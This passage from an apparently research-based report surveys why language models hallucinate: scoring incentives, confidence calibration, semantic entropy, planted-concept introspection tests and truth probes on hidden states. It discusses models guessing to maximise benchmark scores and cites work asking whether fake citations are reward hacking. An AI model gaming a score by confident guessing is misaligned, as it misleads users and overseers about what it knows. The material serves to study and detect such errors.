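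### Why guessing survives further training

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce errors like these. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to evaluate the models work against this goal. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so always guessing gives the best expected score. On a test of 100 questions, a model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on the other 60, with a 10% chance of being right on each, would score 46 on average, with 54 errors. A model that answers the same 40 correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest would score 40, with no errors, and would rank lower.

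They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering and 0 by declining. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

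Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and declined the rest, so o4-mini had the higher accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

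This shows that common tests reward guessing. It is less clear how much of the hallucination in current models results from that reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* names both missing knowledge and incentives as causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the earlier paper does not separate the two by experiment.

### What the theorems leave open

A model can therefore make errors without any special fault. The model of the 1,000 birthdays predicts as well as its data allows, yet a fifth of its statements are false. This favours the one-process view of how errors arise. But the theorems treat a model as a probability distribution over outputs, so they can't show whether its hidden states are the same for right and wrong answers. Miao and Kearns's bigram models have no hidden states, yet their errors increased with the share of rare facts, as the transformers'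 errors did.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state this limit explicitly. They prove that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They wanted a result that didn't depend on a model's internal mechanics. They also note that the framework has no semantic notion of truth, because it counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training text can produce. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which rules out any clue to which of them are true.

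The birthday example shows how large an internal difference between correct and incorrect answers could still be. Suppose one feature in the model records whether the model has seen a person's birthday. All the errors concern the 200 people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and apart from the occasional lucky guess, all the correct answers concern other people. This feature would detect errors with an AUROC above 0.999, but like the voltmeter on the faulty calculator, it would not be a truth signal. A truth signal is impossible for those 200 people because nothing in the training text favours the correct date over the other 364. Kalai and Vempala consider their theory consistent with the evidence that models can often detect their own hallucinations. They argue that even an ideal model would generate falsehoods if its goal were to predict text.

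*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a transformer has no internal representation of what it knows and no mechanism for withholding an answer, so better scoring can't remove the cause of hallucination. Its evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks answers against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail, which eliminated false answers in the paper's tests. This is evidence that an external check works, but it doesn't show that the model has no internal representation of what it knows. Declining to answer also doesn't need a special mechanism, since "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other.

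The difficulty is producing that sequence at the right times, and the SimpleQA figures suggest that GPT-5-mini partly managed it. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Telling it to guess raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly by only 6. Assuming the instruction left its other answers unchanged, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe declining as just another pattern that a model learns to reproduce. But for the model to decline so selectively, its processing must differ in some way between the questions it answers and those it declines, though familiarity with the subject might be enough to explain the difference.

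The singleton bound also doesn't explain errors about facts that a model has learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description with one decisive detail. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, but a model may choose Einstein because he is so closely associated with the theory. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Models made many of these errors despite answering the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately. In those cases the model had learned the facts it needed to reject its answer, so a truth signal is at least possible, unlike for a birthday that the model never saw.

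## Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

A model that can decline the questions it would get wrong must have some information about which ones those are. The easiest place to look for that information is the model's confidence. Researchers measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to its answer, by how often repeated samples agree, or by the percentage the model states when asked. These methods mostly don't examine the network's internals, so they can show that confidence correlates with accuracy but not why.

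### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To check this, researchers sort the answers by confidence, divide them into bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here is an invented example with 400 answers in four equal bins:

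| Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

ECE = (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.12) / 4 = 0.10

This model's confidence is too high by 10 percentage points on average. But ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table is right 55% of the time. Another model with the same accuracy could have an ECE of 0 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.55, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.5. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.73 (counting answers in the same bin as ties).

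Anyone with the table could also correct the first model's numbers, reading 0.95 as 0.83 and so on. That would lower its ECE to 0, but its AUROC would stay at 0.73 because the order of the answers wouldn't change. AUROC is more informative about whether right and wrong answers differ inside a model, because poor calibration may only mean that the numbers are on the wrong scale.

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities produced by T5, BART and GPT-2 on question-answering tasks were well calibrated. They concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no", though they also studied ways to improve calibration, such as further training and adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

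### Asking a model whether it is right

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better calibration. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can do well on the original questions by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is right.

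For open questions, the researchers devised a test called P(True). The model writes an answer, which they put into a new prompt with the question and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers in general. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are answers it already rates as likely.

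Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them improved P(True) further on short-answer tasks. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The five answers are James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington, and Thomas Jefferson twice, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". P(True) would be low whether the model rejected Monroe because it has learned that Jefferson was the third president or because Jefferson appears twice among the answers and Monroe only once.

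P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is the model's prediction, made before it answers, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and recorded what fraction were right. They then added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict that fraction from the question. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions, which measures how well they separated questions it usually got right from the rest. One version was trained only on trivia, and the other on the first four tasks together.

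| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but only weakly to story completion, where the model gave uniformly low scores. Calibration on new tasks was often poor. Still, P(IK) changed sensibly when the prompt included information absent from training. The score for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before it. Misleading hints to mathematics problems distorted the scores to some extent.

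### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the question

A model could score well on P(IK) without any information about itself, by recognising which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models, A and B, of the same design but trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. Model A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's.

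They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Models A and B predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own results slightly better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). So some, but not most, of the signal is specific to the model.

*A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* predicts whether a strong model will answer a question correctly without using that model. The researchers ran only the questions through smaller open models and trained a lightweight classifier on the resulting vectors. With vectors from Llama3-8B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA, which Kadavath and colleagues also used, and 0.643 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The TriviaQA score is close to the 0.864 for a model predicting its own trivia results, though the comparison is rough because the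 two studies used different models. Much of the apparent self-knowledge on trivia therefore seems to be knowledge about the questions. Like a detector of unfamiliar names, such knowledge can flag many errors without measuring whether an answer is true.

Kadavath and colleagues also point out that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what people say. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training text could be confident in it for the same reason it is confident in a fact.

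### Confidence after further training

Most of these results concern base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Their calibration is unsurprising because the training penalty described earlier favours it. Later training for conversation has other goals. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the base GPT-4 model as highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and shows that further training made its calibration significantly worse.

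Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in a model trained on human preferences, which was much too confident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three tests. In a choice between two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. Because the same constant worked across several tests, the training had probably exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information it carried about accuracy.

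*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this account by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than a version with additional training on which of two responses people prefer. Pretraining and imitation training reward probabilities that match frequencies, while preference training doesn't. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

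Further training doesn't always damage calibration, however. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and further-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, and found lower ECE and higher AUROC in the further-trained versions at every size tested. The effect evidently depends on the model and its training. Much of the lost calibration can also be restored with the help of another model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model as a reference to correct GPT-4o's confidence, which cut its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

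How closely confidence tracks accuracy also depends on the model's size and quality. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Developers' more recent reports tend to give rates of right, wrong and declined answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Its score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was about 33. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers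 and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. The rate of wrong answers alone doesn't show whether a model has become more knowledgeable or just more willing to guess. To find out whether a model declines the right questions, a tester has to make it answer them anyway, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini with and without penalties for errors.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence without giving them the option to abstain. They then studied the models' choices to answer or abstain, and concluded that confidence governs those choices. But the connection is unreliable. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models often bet against their own high-confidence predictions in a prediction market. When a user challenged them, they gave up some high-confidence answers and kept some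 low-confidence ones. Stronger, better calibrated models were sometimes less consistent than weaker ones.

### Semantic entropy

Open answers create a difficulty for any measure based on probability, because a model can word one answer in many ways. If it divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", each wording has a low probability even when the model is certain of the city. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues designed to detect arbitrary errors, measures how widely the answers vary in meaning:

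1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy.

semantic entropy = −sum of P(group) × ln P(group), over all groups

When the probabilities aren't available, the share of the samples in each group can replace them. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, in various wordings, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

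−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

If all ten answers meant Canberra, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten named different cities, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. A user could set a threshold and have the software withhold answers when the entropy exceeds it.

In one real example, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave a wrong account of the function of STARD10, a protein that transports fats. Further samples connected the protein with the cell's internal skeleton, genetic recombination and fat metabolism, so the entropy was high. The grouping step can go wrong. When asked for the launch date of a television service, the model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

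Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over wordings reached 0.691, P(True) reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state reached 0.687. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it needs no training on labelled errors.

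The method's main limitation, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a misconception. In the Australian example, ten answers of "Sydney" would give an entropy of 0, just as ten answers of "Canberra" would. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* makes the same criticism of repeated prompting in general, which measures a model's confidence in itself.

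The results are evidence that something inside a model is related to which of its answers are true. Hidden states determine the probabilities from which the software samples, so whatever makes the answers vary must already be in the network. Many errors therefore differ internally from correct answers, but the difference is one of uncertainty, as it was for the missing birthdays.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

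In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) rewarded models for predicting when they would be right, to see what information the models used. They tested ten open-weight models from four developers, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The multiple-choice questions came from science and humanities exams, medical exams, and arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. The science and humanities questions and the arithmetic problems each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five sets in all.

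They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They also measured output consistency, which shows how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not. Confident errors like the second case are where a prediction based on consistency differs from one based on truth.

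The researchers then trained a copy of each model, together with a linear probe on its final hidden state, to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model might train on anatomy and surgery and be tested on ophthalmology. Before training, they asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage, and these statements had almost no relation to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of that improvement may come from using a probe instead of a verbal statement, rather than from the training.

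On the medical questions, the trained predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from blind guessing among four options, although its real accuracy was often lower. A prediction below 25% would have made sense only if the model had some signal that its favoured option was probably wrong. There is no sign of a strong truth signal, though a weak one might not have pushed the predictions that low.

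On arithmetic, the pattern reversed, and the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and training had included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of similar size. The model could therefore learn which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every set.

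The same pattern appeared across individual questions. Yax and colleagues measured how close in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. Predictions were closer to true accuracy for questions near the training data and closer to consistency for questions further away. On science and medicine, models learned to follow consistency early in training. They later learned the accuracy of the training questions almost perfectly, but what they learned about accuracy didn't carry over to new topics.

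The probe sat at the end of the network, where the hidden state already contains the output scores and therefore the consistency, which could explain why its predictions followed consistency. Yax and colleagues repeated the work with the probe halfway through the network. Predictions became less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.55, but still followed consistency. The close match to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. So information about how consistent the answers will be is present well before the output, at least after this training.

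They compare tracking consistency to a first-person view, in which the model reads something about its own state, and tracking accuracy to a third-person view, in which it learns its record from examples. They suggest that confident errors may be undetectable from a model's internal state, since a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their results make this plausible for small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, but don't establish it. The probe read the hidden state before the model had settled on an answer, and a different method might find information that this training didn't. The predictions can still be useful, since consistency and accuracy usually go together when a model is good at a subject.

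Kumaran (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. When models could opt out of answering, their stated confidence matched whether they would commit to an answer better than whether the answer was right. People may be similar. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw reflected the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

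### Noticing a planted concept

Some researchers study self-knowledge more directly, by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it detects the change. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) traces the method to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who introduced it in 2025. The experimenter finds a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a concept such as "oceans", adds it to those states during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. The model succeeds if it reports the injection and names the concept. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the experimenter used the best layer and strength.

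A model's reports may understate what its hidden states contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model wrote that nothing had happened, but when they converted its intermediate hidden states into token predictions, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to about 40% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

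It is unclear whether such a success involves introspection. The title of *Introspection or entropy?* names one alternative, and there are others. Adding a large vector disturbs the whole computation, which might make a "yes" more likely whatever the question. Adding the direction for "oceans" also makes the word "oceans" more likely, so the model could name the concept without inspecting its own state. A low rate of false alarms without an injection doesn't rule out these explanations, because nothing has disturbed the computation in those trials. A better control is to inject the concept and ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

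In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to reason about their own temperature setting and found that the models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this standard. The comparisons of P(IK) across models apply a similar test to confidence, and in those the model had a small advantage over a third party.

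Even if a model could detect planted concepts perfectly, that would not show that it could tell whether its answers were true. The network contains everything needed to determine whether "oceans" is active, but whether Sydney is the capital of Australia is a fact about the world. A model could accurately report that the concept of Sydney was active and that it was about to answer "Sydney", and still have no indication that the answer was wrong. An injection may also be easier to notice than a false belief from training, because it is a sudden disturbance from outside, while the false belief is an ordinary part of the model.

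Different internal causes can also produce the same low confidence. A model completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" might spread its probability over many cities because a feature that activates on unfamiliar names suppresses every candidate, or because no city is strongly associated with the name. The samples, the semantic entropy and the AUROC could be identical either way. They would be enough to warn a user about the answer, but only measurements inside the network could show which process produced the low confidence.

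## Classifiers that read truth from hidden states

A confidence score is a single number, and it can be as high for a misconception as for a fact. A model's hidden states contain thousands of numbers at every layer and token, some of which might distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when confidence doesn't. Researchers look for them with classifiers called probes.

### Building a truth probe

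Researchers fit a truth probe, as described earlier, to the hidden states of labelled statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" (true) and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" (false). The stricter tests leave whole topics out of the fitting, not just individual statements. The usual classifier is logistic regression:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant added to that sum. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1.5 and 0.5 with b = −0.5, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and P(true) would be 0.88. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −ln P(correct label), the same kind of penalty that developers use to train language models. The hidden states with a P(true) of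 exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary. Researchers call w a truth direction because it points at a right angle to this boundary, toward the true side.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes create the direction they report. They fitted four kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for statements about animals, and all four had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the information comes from the model's training.

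Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggest that training on text alone could give a model some notion of truth, because the model needs one to predict what comes next. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

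*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer. The artificial training data grouped true statements with other true statements and false with false, so a model that could tell them apart would predict later text better. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it also learned to separate true from false statements along a direction, which further lowered its prediction loss. If real models learn truth this way, the direction reflects which statements tend to appear together, and a misconception that otherwise reliable writers often repeat could be encoded as true.

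### Judging statements that the model reads

In one of the first large tests, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a classifier, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. At the best of five layers, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA2-7B, both early open models. With LLaMA2-7B, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When asked directly whether statements were true, after seeing a few solved examples, OPT-6.7B was only 54% accurate. As a control, they trained the classifier on shuffled labels, and it reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% on the real labels.

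The classifier could also tell a true sentence from a false one when their probabilities were misleading. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first is short and common in the training text. The classifier correctly scored the first lower, at 0.03 compared with 0.62. But it also made odd mistakes, such as scoring "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" at 0.05 when "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" got 0.99.

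A probe trained on labels can only be as good as the labels, which is a problem for questions that people can't answer reliably. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore devised contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes each yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. Finally, it looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, with the lowest average loss:

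loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. The second measures confidence, since one of the two answers should be clearly false. Three invented cases show why the method needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
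| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

A probe could minimize the first term alone by assigning 0.5 to every answer, or the second alone by classifying every answer as false. Using both terms still doesn't determine which side of the boundary is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored each test under both labelings and kept the better result.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions and left one model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the sets. For the other five, their probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on labels. Some of the sets tested judgements, such as whether a film review was positive, rather than facts. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make mistakes more likely. This had little effect on most of the models,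 but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them. In this model, at least, the information was still in the hidden states when the output got worse.

Contrast-consistent search finds a prominent feature that differs between the two versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this feature may not represent knowledge.

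### Separating truth from plausibility

True sentences are often likely, so a probe could succeed by measuring how plausible the text is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used negation to separate truth from probability. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the probability given by LLaMA-2-70B had a correlation of 0.85. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, since the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on text with no factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely or the 100th most likely. Where true statements tended to be less probable, these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95%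 accurate on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models tested.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose which hidden states to study. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from a run on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of hidden states affected the choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE". One was at the city's name and another at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The third, which they concentrated on, was at the end of the statement, including the full stop, where the model could have combined the city and the country.

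They then altered these states. They computed one truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones, and another by logistic regression. Adding a direction to the hidden states of a false statement should make the model call the statement true, if the model uses the direction. They measured the effect with D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE":

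effect = (D after the push − D before) / (D for true statements − D before)

If D averaged −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, a push that raised the false statements' average to 0.35 would have an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean the model accepted false statements as readily as true ones.

Marks and Tegmark derived directions in LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states from statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements had an effect of 0.85 on false statements, and subtracting it had an effect of 0.97 on true ones. The logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements with very similar accuracy. A direction can therefore separate true statements from false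 ones without having much influence on the model's verdict.

The direction taken from likely and unlikely text still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was poor at recognising truth. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so pushing towards "probable" may have worked almost as well as pushing towards "true". Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" with such simple, uncontroversial statements.

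### Negated statements and more capable models

Hidden states can encode both truth and plausibility. Suppose one direction represents truth and another represents how closely two words are associated. "Paris is in France" scores high on both, while "Paris is not in France" scores low on truth but still high on association. A probe trained only on statements without "not" can rely on either direction, and if it relies on association, it will get the negated statements backwards. Marks and Tegmark observed something close to this in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in layers after that.

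Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed early truth probes for failing on negated statements. Bao and colleagues tested whether the models were responsible. They used statements collected by Bürger and colleagues (2024), whose own probe handles negation by fitting one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with the versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, the choice of probe hardly mattered. These results support their view that the model limits how well probes work, though they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success.

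### The model's own answers

In all these tests, the researcher supplied the statement. A model that reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may represent the sentence as false even if it would be unlikely to generate it. When the model itself answers "Sydney", its processing has ranked Sydney first, so any signal that the answer was false was either absent or too weak to change the ranking. Accuracy on supplied statements therefore shows what a model can recognise, but only tests on its own answers give direct evidence of how it produces them.

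The two tasks also differ in what a probe could detect instead of truth. Azaria and Mitchell usually made a true and a false statement about the same subject, so a probe couldn't separate them by how familiar the subject was. A model's own errors come mostly from hard questions and obscure subjects, so a probe that detected only difficulty could identify many of them. This makes results on a model's own errors harder to interpret, although they matter more for this report's question.

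Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier only on supplied statements, then tested it on sentences that OPT-6.7B generated. They had the model write a sentence after each of a series of true statements, always choosing the most probable token. Three people checked the 245 factual sentences that resulted, and about half were true. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it was right only 56% to 64% of the time because it labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Using some of the sentences to choose a better threshold raised its accuracy to between 65% and 71%. They thought the looser wording of the generated sentences could explain part of the drop in accuracy, since their truth was less clear-cut. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, but it is true in winter.

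They also describe how a model might recognise an error only after making it. GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. "Smallest" was a plausible word after "Pluto is the", since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it left few true ways to finish the sentence. The hidden state at the full stop could indicate that the sentence is false even if no hidden state indicated that "smallest" was a mistake when the model chose it.

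The choice of token therefore matters. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) compared probes at different positions in the question and the reply, using base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Probes detected errors best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Sydney" in the reply "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large city on the coast". The hidden state at the last token of that reply also has to encode the remark about the coast. This may partly explain why Farquhar and colleagues' classifier, which read the final hidden state, did only modestly well.

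The probes transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained on one set of questions often scored above chance on another, but so did a method that used only the model's output probabilities. Most of the probes' advantage over chance disappeared when they were compared with that method, except between tasks that called for similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several ways rather than one. Bao and colleagues, however, report that probes trained only on supplied statements generalised well to other tasks, including judging 20 sampled answers to each of a set of trivia questions. Both could be right, because a probe can transfer well without improving on the output probabilities.

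Hidden states also contained information about the kind of error. Orgad and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. For some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. For others, it gave two competing answers or many different ones. Probes could predict these patterns from the hidden states, which therefore contained more than a single measure of correctness. This suggests that errors that look alike on one run can be produced differently inside the model.

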